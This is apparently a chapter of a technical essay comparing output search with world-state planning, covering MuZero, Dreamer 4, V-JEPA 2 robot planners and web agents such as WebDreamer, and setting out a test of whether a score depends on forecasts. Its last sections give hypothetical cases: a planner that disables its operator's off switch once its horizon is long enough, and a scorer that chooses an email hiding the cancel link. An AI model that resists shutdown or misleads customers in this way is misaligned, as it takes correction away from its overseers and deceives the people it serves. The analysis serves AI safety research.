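Search improves learning as well as play, because the network learns to propose the moves that the search selected, and better proposals make the next search stronger. Hamrick and colleagues measured this effect on eight tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100. A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets had a median score of 46.7. Using full search only to compute the training targets raised the median to 68.5, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7.

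Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with $K = 5$ imagined steps, for one million batches of data. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. In chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero without being given the rules, and in Go it did slightly better with a smaller network at each node. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's. The previous best program, R2D2, which learned without a world model, had a median of 1,921 per cent, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. A variant that ran new searches on old games reached a median of 731 per cent from 200 million frames of play, about a hundredth of the data.

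### Value equivalence

MuZero's loss does not compare hidden states with the real board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues let the hidden states take any form that helps predict rewards, values and moves. In the robot's case, a model could minimize the loss by predicting a cost of 6 for one route and 4 for the other, without representing water or the floor. The original dynamics function gives only one next hidden state for each action. It cannot branch into one future with a slip and one without, so it would have to include the risk of a slip in the expected cost.

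This aim is called value equivalence. He and colleagues define a model as value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if it gives the correct $k$-step update for all of them. That update is the expected reward over $k$ steps plus the discounted value of the state reached at the end. As $k$ grows without limit, the value term vanishes, and the model must give the correct total reward for every policy in the set.

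A model that is value equivalent for every deterministic policy is good enough to find an optimal plan, but a model that is value equivalent only for the robot's existing policy may not be. If the robot has only ever taken the dry route, a model can assign 4 to that route and any number to the wet route and still be value equivalent for that policy. Such a model can forecast everything the robot normally does and be useless for comparing the two routes.

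"Predicted world state" therefore fits MuZero only loosely. Its search adds up predicted rewards and values, and its hidden states need not contain a description of the board that a person could recover. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version to predict its observations, which made the model slightly more accurate but left the program's behaviour much the same. MuZero does still compare actions by their expected effects on the game, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define a world model broadly enough to include it, with a modelled state that can be anything from pixels or objects to rewards and values alone.

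### What MuZero's model learns

He and colleagues tested how far MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, a task of landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so a wrong forecast could not be put down to chance. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the error was the difference between the real and the predicted total reward:

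$$\left| \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} \left( u_{t+k} - r_t^k \right) \right|$$

When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily with horizon length, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its training data.

He and colleagues took positions from the agents' games and measured the model's error on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. This held in all three games and at every stage of training they examined.

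Many of those sequences were unlike anything a sensible player would try, so He and colleagues also tested the models on better play. They took a model from one point in an agent's training and used it to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Models were most accurate on policies from their own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, stronger policies. A search that uses such a model may therefore be unable to identify a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

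The last experiment tested whether the model could support planning from scratch. He et al. gave every action the same prior probability, an approach they called free search, and estimated the value of new nodes by playing random actions inside the model. Free search with the real game as its model served as a benchmark. With MuZero's learned model, it worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the real game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the learned probabilities helped. Planning then beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the real game, but it never beat the policy network in Breakout.

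The learned probabilities seem to make the search more efficient by directing it toward good moves. They also seem to keep it near familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. He et al. tested this second effect in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found that the model's errors were smaller on the sequences the search explored with the learned probabilities than on those it explored without them.

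These results come from three fairly simple games, and the planning experiment left out the value network to test the model on its own. The complete MuZero program played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that MuZero's search is good at improving on what the agent already does but unreliable for judging plans unlike anything it has tried. The search is less likely to consider an unusual plan, and the score it gives one is less reliable.

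### Models that predict frames or features

Other world models learn to predict the environment as well as the reward. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of robot world models, the early system Deep Visual Foresight predicted future camera images pixel by pixel and used them in MPC. PlaNet predicted compact learned features instead of pixels. Its successors in the Dreamer line use a world model mainly to generate imagined experience for training a policy.

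*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learns in three stages. First, its world model learns from video to predict compressed frames, which a decoder can turn back into pictures. The developers then add a policy and a reward predictor and train both on recorded play. Finally, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model generates. In the game, the agent uses this policy to choose its actions, without searching at each move.

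Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent. Hafner and colleagues designed the network so that information about the current task cannot reach the frame predictions. The predictions therefore depend on the agent's actions but not on its goal, which removes one way for the goal to bias them.

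TD-MPC2 still plans at every step. It samples action sequences, some of them from a learned policy, scores each by its predicted rewards plus a final value, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. Like MuZero, it learns to predict rewards and values, but it also learns to predict the features that its encoder will compute from the next real observation, which the original MuZero did not. This ties its hidden states more closely to the environment. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 104 simulated control tasks, where it did better than earlier methods while using the same settings for every task. They also trained models of different sizes, each on 80 tasks at once, and the average score out of 100 rose from 16.0 with one million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, a successor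 that covers hundreds of tasks with one world model and takes instructions in words.

V-JEPA 2-AC has no reward predictor. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) explains that its developers first trained a video encoder on 22 million videos and images. They then trained a second network, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, to predict the features of the next frame from the current frame and a movement of the arm. A user specifies the task with a photograph of the finished result. The planner looks for the actions whose predicted features come closest to those of the photograph:

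$$\arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

$P$ gives the features predicted after the last action, $s$ is the position of the arm, and $z$ and $z_g$ are the features of the current frame and the photograph. The double bars add up the differences between the predicted features and those of the photograph. The score depends only on what the camera would see at the end, so it doesn't change if the arm breaks a cup outside the picture.

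| System | What the model predicts | How the system chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rewards, values and its own search results | Tree search at every move |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed video frames and rewards | A policy trained on imagined play |
| TD-MPC2 | Learned features, rewards and values | MPC with sampled action sequences |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Features of the next video frame | MPC towards a goal photograph |

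Planning is much faster when the model predicts features instead of whole images. *V-JEPA 2* compares its planner with one based on Cosmos, a model that generates video. On the same graphics card, Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose one action using 80 samples per round, so moving a single object took more than an hour. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action using 800 samples per round. However, predicted features are harder to audit, according to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). A person can watch a predicted video and see a hand passing through a table, but features have to go through a separate decoder first, and the decoder can add details that weren't in the prediction.

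### Robots in 2025 and 2026

V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a policy that maps camera images directly to movements, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent of trials, respectively. Each percentage comes from 20 trials. For these tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC also needed two intermediate photographs, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination.

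MPC helped the arm recover from inaccurate forecasts. In one test, the movement with the best predicted result pointed in the right direction but covered only about half the distance. Because the planner took a new observation after every action, it could cover the remaining distance in later steps. The planner was more vulnerable to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer which way each movement would go, and the developers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

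In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the same kind of planner was given only the final photograph and failed every time it tried to move a cup or a box. To move a cup, a robot must first reach for it, which can make the scene look less like the final photograph. A planner that predicts only a short way ahead then rejects the movement. Predicting further ahead is difficult because errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

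The study's solution was to plan on two time scales. One world model predicts the effects of large movements, up to a few seconds long, and a planner uses it to find a rough path to the state shown in the final photograph. The first predicted state on that path becomes the goal for a second planner, which works out the small movements. Both planners replan at every step. Success rose from 0 to 70 per cent with the cup and from 0 to 60 per cent with the box, over 50 trials each, and from 30 to 70 per cent on opening and closing drawers. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a position 75 steps away, it rose from 17 to 61 per cent.

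In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models would help. They trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Each task again came with one photograph of the final state. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded at grasping an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifting it in 50 per cent, and moving it to a new place in 27 per cent. Each round of planning took several seconds on several graphics cards, which is too slow for continuous movement.

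The table compares these planners with the best direct policy in the same study. π0-FAST and π0.5 are policies that follow written instructions.

| Planner | Task | Planner's success | Best direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, with intermediate photographs | Move a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% (Octo) |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, final photograph only | Move a cup / a box | 0% / 0% | 68% / 36% (π0.5) |
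| Two-speed planner, final photograph only | Move a cup / a box | 70% / 60% | 68% / 36% (π0.5) |
| RoboJEPA, final photograph only | Grasp an object | 67% | 22% (π0-FAST) |
| RoboJEPA, final photograph only | Lift an object | 50% | 12% (π0-FAST) |
| RoboJEPA, final photograph only | Move an object | 27% | 53% (π0.5) |

The results in the rows come from different laboratories, which used different objects and training data, so the two-speed planner's 70 per cent does not show that it would beat RoboJEPA on the same task. Comparisons with the direct policies are also uneven because a photograph and a sentence convey different information about a goal. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the policies did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. A planner that works from a photograph avoids this problem but needs someone to supply a photograph of the goal.

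In one of RoboJEPA's simulated tests, the robot had to push an object to a new place and finish with its arm exactly where it started. Only the object's position distinguished the goal from the starting scene, so the planner had to predict that lowering the arm and pushing would move the object. No model succeeded until its training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, while simple reaching movements had appeared at about a hundredth of that amount.

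Both the training method and the size of the model mattered. In a task that required reaching around a kitchen appliance, a model with 300 million parameters at first did better than one with a billion. These models had been trained to use their own predictions as input for only two steps. After Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training and used sharper images, larger training runs reliably gave better results.

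Several other papers from autumn 2026 report large gains. The model in *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects and reached 86.1 per cent success across four kinds of robot-arm task, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2. Part of the gain came from a better method of predicting the effects of actions, which reached 58.3 per cent without the separate objects. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a single model that can either act directly or use its world model to choose among sampled actions. It raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks involving contact with objects and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on long tasks, and it planned 32 times faster than earlier models of its type.

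*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) applied the approach to driving without a trained driving policy. The planner predicted the results of 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds and chose the one that came closest to a goal about 20 metres away. On average, the chosen path ended within 4.0 metres of the goal, or within 2.8 metres when the planner considered 8,192 paths. The goals were later recordings from the car's sensors, which isolates the quality of the world model. A car on the road has no recording of the future, so another part of the system would have to supply the goal.

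## Systems that fall between the two

A web agent chooses among lines such as "click Electronics" and "type disk into the search box". Each candidate is a short text, like an answer in best-of-N, but it is also an action, like a robot's movement, because other software carries it out on a web page. We have to look at the score to tell which kind of search selected the line.

### A test for mixed systems

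A simple experiment separates output search from world-state planning. Keep the candidate text fixed, change what the system predicts would follow from using it, and see whether the score changes. Let $s(x, y, f)$ be the score of candidate $y$ for request $x$ under forecast $f$. The tester swaps in another forecast, $f'$, and computes

$$\Delta = s(x, y, f') - s(x, y, f)$$

In output search, $\Delta$ is zero for every $f'$. In world-state planning, at least some forecasts raise or lower the score.

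Suppose an agent has to free up space on a laptop, and one candidate command deletes a folder named "old_photos". The agent's world model predicts that this will remove 12 gigabytes of duplicate pictures, and the command scores 0.9. The tester then replaces that prediction with one in which the folder holds the only copies of the pictures. If the score drops to 0.1, the score depends on predicted consequences. A scorer that checks only the command's syntax returns 0.9 both times.

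The new forecast has to differ in content, because wording alone can affect a score. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 choose among actions on a phone using predicted screens. The predictions improved its choices by 2.5 percentage points in their original format, but by only 1.2 points when converted to plain text or a list of screen elements. A careful tester therefore also tries a reworded forecast with the same content, and checks that changing the predicted outcome has a larger effect than changing the wording.

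The test also requires a forecast that someone can replace. If a scorer has learned about consequences only through training, the test shows only that its score doesn't use an explicit forecast.

World-state planners differ greatly from one another, so a positive result leads to three further questions.

Systems differ in how much of the world their model covers. If the laptop agent's model predicts only free disk space, both forecasts are "12 gigabytes free", and the loss of the photographs cannot affect the score.

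A backup program might repeat the deletion in the owner's online storage overnight. A planner with a horizon of one command misses this unless its score includes an estimate of later events.

Once the search has selected a command, the agent can either run it immediately or print it for the owner to read. This is Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents.

### Agents that predict the next page

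Many recent agents forecast in words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey these systems and define a text world model as a function that takes the present state $s_t$ and a possible action $a_t$ and returns a text describing the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

The predicted state can be text that describes a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to write this text, train a model on records of past actions and their results, or have a model write a program that computes the next state. In two structured text environments, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99 per cent of the time. They do much worse in open-ended environments, such as a simulated web shop, and errors build up over several steps.

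Agents use these models as simulators or as checkers. A simulator predicts the result of each candidate action so the agent can pick the best. A checker examines actions the agent has already proposed. The simplest kind lets an action through only if its predicted result looks successful. Other checkers rank several actions, and if none looks good enough, a system called WAC sends them all back for rewriting, with reasons. Both uses give a positive result on the test, because a different forecast can change which action goes ahead.

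WebDreamer is an early example of the simulator. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built it around OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4o proposes several actions for the current page and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. A world model describes how the page would change after each remaining action.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings.
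4. The program carries out the action with the highest average, reads the new page and starts again.

This method is model-predictive control with states written as sentences. A click's score is the average rating of its forecasts, so forecasts rated 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give it 0.67. If all three forecasts are instead an error page rated 0, the same click scores 0. Each forecast covers one page and one click, but its rating concerns progress on the whole task, so the score covers more of the future than the forecast does.

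Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that picks each action directly. They tested both on copies of websites (VisualWebArena) and on real websites (the other two benchmarks). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Dreamer-7B is a small model they made by training Qwen2-VL-7B on 3.1 million recorded web actions.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
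|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, no forecast | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, forecasts by GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, forecasts by Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer, forecasts by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Tree search on the pages themselves | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |

The benchmarks are small. With GPT-4o's forecasts, WebDreamer completed about 14 more tasks out of 233 on the first, 11 more out of 100 on the second and 5 more out of 104 on the third. The three middle rows differ only in the forecaster, and success differs among them, so the forecasts affect which actions are chosen.

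Unlike the direct agent, WebDreamer also compares several actions, which could help even without forecasts. Gu and colleagues tested this on the shopping tasks by removing the forecasts and having the scorer rate the actions directly. This version did slightly better than the direct agent and much worse than the full system. Looking two or three steps ahead instead of one reduced the benefit. The model tended to generate helpful next actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every option looked promising.

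A prediction can be accurate and still leave out the detail that matters for choosing an action. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a training method that addresses this. The world model predicts the result of an action, and a second model then receives the prediction and two real pages, one produced by that action and one by a different action. The world model earns a reward if the second model picks the right page. On new examples, where guessing would be right half the time, the second model picked the right page 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent when the predictions came from WebDreamer's trained model.

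The study also included a comparison very close to the test above. A ranking model had to put the best of five actions first, and only the forecasts attached to the actions varied. A ranker trained without forecasts succeeded 55.8 per cent of the time. Rankers trained with forecasts succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time when the forecasts came from an earlier world model, WebWorld, and 72.7 per cent when they came from the new one. In a separate test on complete tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8 per cent when it chose among five, and 28.5 per cent when it also saw the predicted result of each.

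### How much the forecasts add

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical case for forecasts in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They prove that if an agent scores each step by how good it looks at the time, then for any beam width there is an environment in which beam search discards the best path after the first step. Suppose three first steps look worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and only the third leads to a reward of 10. A beam that keeps two options drops the third, while a planner that simulates one step ahead finds the reward and chooses that step.

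This is a worst-case result. A wider beam would solve this example, and the one-step planner would fail if the reward arrived several steps later. The proof also allows step scores that carry no information about the future, but a well-trained scorer may have learned which steps tend to succeed.

Tang and colleagues measured how much forecasts add to a scorer of that kind. They define the decision value of a world model as

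$$\mathrm{DV} = A_{\text{with forecasts}} - A_{\text{without forecasts}}$$

where $A$ is any measure of how well the system chooses. The two scorers must have the same training and see the same candidates, so that they differ only in the forecasts.

Tang and colleagues trained a model on recorded demonstrations to rank phone actions, given the goal and the current screen. In about 96 per cent of comparisons, it scored an action that matched the demonstration above one that did not. The confidence of the model that proposed the actions was higher for the matching action in 78 per cent of comparisons. When they retrained the ranker with predicted screens as an extra input, its result changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

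The ranker also did well on complete phone tasks. Paired with each of three models that proposed actions, it completed 34.5, 35.3 and 46.6 per cent of 116 tasks. When a separate model instead chose actions by judging predicted screens, the completion rates were 25.3, 27.6 and 42.2 per cent. That judge had no special training for the job, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the predictions. On one set of simple web tasks, the method using predictions did better, completing 38.9 per cent against the ranker's 32.0 per cent.

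These findings seem to conflict with the large gains in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*. The strength of the scorer probably explains much of the difference. The ranker that improved from 55.8 to 72.7 per cent was weak to begin with. WebArbiter, a model of similar size that had learned to reason about each action before judging it, reached 74.6 per cent on the same benchmark without forecasts. Forecasts and better training may give a scorer the same knowledge.

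Better forecasts alone may not help much either. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the real outcomes of candidate actions, which amount to perfect forecasts. At each step their software saved the state of a virtual computer, tried each of three candidate actions, took screenshots of the results and restored the computer. With real outcomes from two steps ahead, a system built on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL completed 50.6 per cent of 360 desktop tasks, compared with 47.4 per cent without them. When the agent also had a tutorial for the task, it completed 57.7 per cent with the real outcomes and 57.4 per cent without.

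In an automated review of 2,116 failed runs, the most common fault was misjudging whether the task was finished. The judge received the future screen but often failed to identify what it showed.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that decide at each step whether to act or to simulate first. Although the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, most of the nine models, though not those in the GPT-5 family, did worse on average when they had access to it. Some hardly ever used it. An agent like this can be a world-state planner at one step and not at the next, so the test applies to single decisions rather than to the whole system.

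A system can pass the test even when its forecasts have low decision value. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, adding predicted text to the tutorial lowered the smallest model's success rate from 46.8 to about 40 per cent, which suggests that the forecasts changed its choices for the worse. By contrast, Tang and colleagues' trained ranker counts as output search because it uses no forecast, even though software carries out every action it selects on a phone.

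### Hard cases

The table applies the test and the three questions to systems that are harder to classify.

| System | Can a changed forecast change the score? | What the model covers | Horizon | What happens to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive-Decoding on a mathematics problem | No, it predicts only more text | Nothing outside the solution | A few steps of text | Becomes the next step |
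| Predictive-Decoding in a household game | Yes | The game's replies | A few actions | The agent plays it |
| Sorting program chosen by running tests | No | Nothing outside the program and its inputs | One run | A developer may install it |
| Chess program | Yes | The board | Several moves | Appears on screen or goes to the opponent |
| Reply chosen by the user's predicted reaction | Yes | A person | One message or many | Staff read it, or the user does |
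| Tree search on real web pages | There is no forecast of the next page | The website itself | As far as it clicks | Already carried out during the search |

**Predictive-Decoding.** A language model that writes one step at a time can pick a likely step that leads nowhere. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, borrow a remedy from model-predictive control. Their method samples $K$ continuations a few steps long, picks one at random with a preference for those the model finds probable, keeps only its first step, and repeats. If $P_k$ is the probability that the model gives to continuation $k$, the chance of picking it is

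$$\frac{e^{P_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{P_j/\tau}}$$

A smaller $\tau$ strengthens the preference for continuations with higher values. In one of the paper's examples, from the text game ALFWorld, the player has to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. Continuations that start by picking up a phone or a keychain each have a value of 0.45, and one that starts by walking to a second table has a value of 0.91. The method walks to the table 98 per cent of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1 and 44 per cent of the time when $\tau$ is 1.

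On a mathematics problem, the continuation is more of the solution. The score depends only on the text, so this is output search no matter how far ahead the method looks. Search that uses step scorers to estimate how a solution will end is also output search.

In ALFWorld, the formula also averages over the game's future replies. Changing an imagined reply from "you pick up the clock" to "nothing happens" can change the score, so the test result is positive. But the score measures only how likely a future is, so a likely failure can outscore an unlikely success. The test shows that a score depends on consequences, but not which consequences raise it. Ma and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the probability with a separate rating of the outcome, which brings the method closer to ordinary planning. The basic version improved accuracy by 7.2 per cent on school arithmetic and 25.3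 per cent in ALFWorld.

**Running the code.** A search that tests candidate programs by running them is output search with an unusually reliable score. For example, a search for a sorting program can run each candidate on a hundred lists and count the correct results. The program text, the lists and the rules of the programming language determine the count, much as the rules of Lean determine whether a proof is valid. The search doesn't need to predict who will use the program or what for.

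The effect of a script that edits a customer database depends on what the database contains. If the search runs the script on a copy of the database and scores the resulting records, it is planning over the states of a small world. The same script can get a different score if the copy contains different records.

Some systems predict test results instead of running the tests. Li and colleagues describe SWE-World, in which a trained model writes a predicted test report for each proposed bug fix, and the system selects the fix with the best report. Editing a report changes which fix is selected, so the choice depends on the predicted results. The model predicts only how the software and its tests behave, and a computer could produce the real report by running the tests.

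A chess program predicts the board after each of its moves and the opponent's replies. If its queen can capture a pawn but the predicted reply captures the queen, the move's score falls sharply. Because the score depends on the predicted board, chess programs are world-state planners, and they may look many moves ahead. Their model covers only the pieces and the rules, which is a large part of why people consider them harmless. Their candidate moves do not include distracting the opponent or cutting the power to the clock, and the model could not predict the effects of either.

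**A reply scored by its predicted effect on the reader.** Suppose a company's chatbot has drafted the sentence "Your refund will take ten days." One scorer checks it against the refund policy and rates its clarity. A second scorer uses a model of the customer to predict what will happen next, and scores the sentence on that prediction. If the prediction changes from "the customer thanks the company" to "the customer cancels the contract", only the second score falls.

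The second chatbot is a world-state planner even though it only produces text, and it models a person. With a horizon of one message, its scoring favours replies that please the customer now, while with a horizon of a year it favours replies that keep the customer paying. In both cases a false statement can score highest, a risk Yudkowsky warned about when answers are scored only on whether they lead to good outcomes.

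Li and colleagues' survey covers many models of users, but as partners for training and testing agents rather than as a way to choose replies. Those models are not very realistic. In one comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real people, many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving. A chatbot that relied on such a model would underestimate how badly people might react to a blunt answer.

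*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) presents a web agent that searches by trying actions in the real environment. It clicks, looks at the page that loads, and has a language model judge whether the task has succeeded, has failed or is on the way to success. To try another branch, the software resets the test website and repeats the clicks that led to the earlier page. The only prediction in this search is the model's judgement that a page is on the way to success.

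The tester therefore has no predicted page to replace. The score still depends on the state of the world, because the agent reads that state directly. The search can undo its mistakes on a website built for testing, but on a live shop one of the branches might do harm by placing an order before the search has chosen anything. Gu and colleagues did not run tree search on real sites because resetting a site to undo an action is not feasible there.

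Searching on the pages themselves works well where it is possible. On VisualWebArena, it completed 26.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 23.6 per cent for WebDreamer, but it took 12 to 16 minutes per task, while WebDreamer took 3 to 4. A later system, *WebOperator* (2025), returns to earlier pages more safely. With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, it completed 54.6 per cent of tasks on the WebArena benchmark, compared with 37.2 per cent for the best earlier tree search with the same model.

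Nguyen and colleagues got their perfect forecasts from the same kind of trial, run on a virtual computer that the software then restored. Trying an action on a disposable copy amounts to a forecast, but trying it on the original means taking the action, even if that step is labeled as part of the search.

### Two older distinctions

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski divides optimisation differently, into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, gets a rating for each, and outputs one at the end. The options don't change as it tries them, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world. Each decision has a real effect and changes what is possible afterwards.

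Under Demski's distinction, best-of-N and the inner loop of a world-state planner both count as selection, because both compare many options before committing to one. The test separates them, but it leaves out whether the choices made along the way have effects of their own, which Demski's distinction takes into account. For example, a program that runs tree search on a disposable copy of a website is doing selection, but on a live site it is at least partly a controller, because each trial click has real effects.

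Control also covers systems that do no search. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without comparing options or predicting anything, so a tester has no candidate scores to check. Demski thinks overlooking such systems is a mistake, because a powerful controller could be badly misaligned without planning.

Many systems belong to both categories. A chess program is a controller over the course of a game, where every move counts, but it uses selection to find each move. WebDreamer has the same structure, with a search before every click. Demski tries several precise definitions of the distinction but isn't fully satisfied with any. Under one of them, only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample because it is clearly selection, yet every organism along the way actually lives or dies.

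A later distinction is between searching the options themselves, called search in the territory, and searching a representation of them, called search in the map. Someone who wants the heaviest stone in a pile can search the territory by comparing the stones in pairs on a balance. They can also weigh each stone once, write the weights in a table and search this map for the largest number. The procedure for finding the maximum can be identical in both cases.

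By this distinction, WebDreamer searches predicted descriptions of web pages, while tree search on real pages searches the pages themselves. Best-of-N is harder to place. It compares actual drafts rather than descriptions of them, so the distinction groups it with clicking through a live shop, although the two have very different effects. The test separates them by what the score depends on.

The distinction is more useful for explaining errors. WebDreamer relies on predicted pages, which may be wrong, whereas tree search uses the actual pages. The test cannot detect wrong predictions, because an accurate prediction and a false one can change the score by the same amount.

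A world model can also be reused for different goals. Dreamer-7B learned how web pages respond to clicks before it was given a particular task, so it can predict the results of actions for whatever goal a user types in. A scorer trained to recognise good essays can't be reused in this way when the goal changes to booking a flight.

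## The argument that risk depends on what is searched

One argument holds that goal-directed risk depends more on what a search scores than on how much searching it does. It has three premises:

1. A search favours whatever raises its score.
2. Gaining resources or avoiding shutdown raises a score only if the score depends on later states of a world in which those things matter.
3. A score that reads only a text does not depend on such states.

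If all three hold, an output search does not favour texts that help a system gain resources, however many texts it compares. A world-state planner may favour actions that do so even when it compares only a few.

The first premise is the least disputed. It applies to mistakes in a score as well as to what the score is meant to measure, because a candidate that exploits a mistake also scores higher. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

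### Three drafts of an email

Suppose a company is raising the price of a subscription, and a language model writes three drafts of an email to customers who may cancel. One program scores the drafts for clarity and accuracy. Another predicts how many customers will cancel after reading each draft and ranks the draft with the fewest predicted cancellations highest.

| Draft | What the customer reads | Clarity and accuracy | Predicted cancellations per 100 customers |
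|---|---|---|---|
| A | The new price, the date it starts and a cancel link at the top | 0.9 | 12 |
| B | The new price and a discount offer, with the cancel link at the bottom | 0.8 | 9 |
| C | Thanks for being a loyal customer, with the price in small print and the cancel link hidden in the account settings | 0.4 | 5 |

The first program sends draft A and the second sends draft C. Both had the same candidates and did the same amount of search. Nobody asked the second program to mislead anyone, but hiding the link was the most effective of the three ways to keep customers.

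A different forecast would change only the second program's choice. If that program predicted that customers who can't find the link would ask their bank to stop the payments, draft C might lead to 14 cancellations, and the program would send draft B.

A search that scores drafts for clarity can still select a harmful one. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a link to a fraudulent website, the link doesn't affect the score, and these drafts are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. The winning draft will contain such a link about one time in a thousand, whether the program compares ten drafts or ten thousand, so the search neither raises nor lowers the risk. The third premise also fails for a scorer trained on real outcomes, such as which past emails kept customers, because it could rank draft C highest without making any forecast.

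### When staying switched on raises a score

A delivery robot shows why the second premise mentions both later states and a world in which resources or survival matter. The robot can deliver one parcel an hour. At the start of each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that its operator switches it off for good. Its planner scores a plan by the number of parcels it expects to deliver over the next $H$ hours. If the robot leaves the switch alone, that number is

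$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} 0.9^t = 9\,(1 - 0.9^H)$$

The robot could instead spend the first hour disabling the switch. It has a 90 per cent chance of still being on to do this, and it then delivers a parcel in every remaining hour, so the expected number is

$$0.9\,(H - 1)$$

With a horizon of five hours, leaving the switch alone scores 3.69 and disabling it scores 3.60. With six hours, the scores are 4.22 and 4.50, so the planner chooses to disable the switch. Over a full day, they are 8.3 and 20.7.

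Suppose the world model omits the switch. The planner predicts $H$ parcels if the robot starts work at once and $H - 1$ if it first spends an hour on what looks like a pointless repair, so it leaves the switch alone however far ahead it plans. Chess programs likewise plan many moves ahead using a model that contains no off switch.

The horizon is one measure of the amount of search, so the amount matters a great deal for the first planner. It makes no difference for the second, because that planner's score cannot reflect the benefit of staying on.

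### Preferences about the future and other preferences

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences that concern only the state of the world after a course of action ends, or long after, from preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. This distinction makes the second premise more precise.

Byrnes uses an example of Yudkowsky's to explain the difference between a preference about the final state and a preference about the process. A diner with a pineapple pizza pays a cent to exchange it for a mushroom one, then pays another cent to change back, and keeps going. This wastes money if the diner cares only about which pizza to eat, but it makes sense if the diner enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

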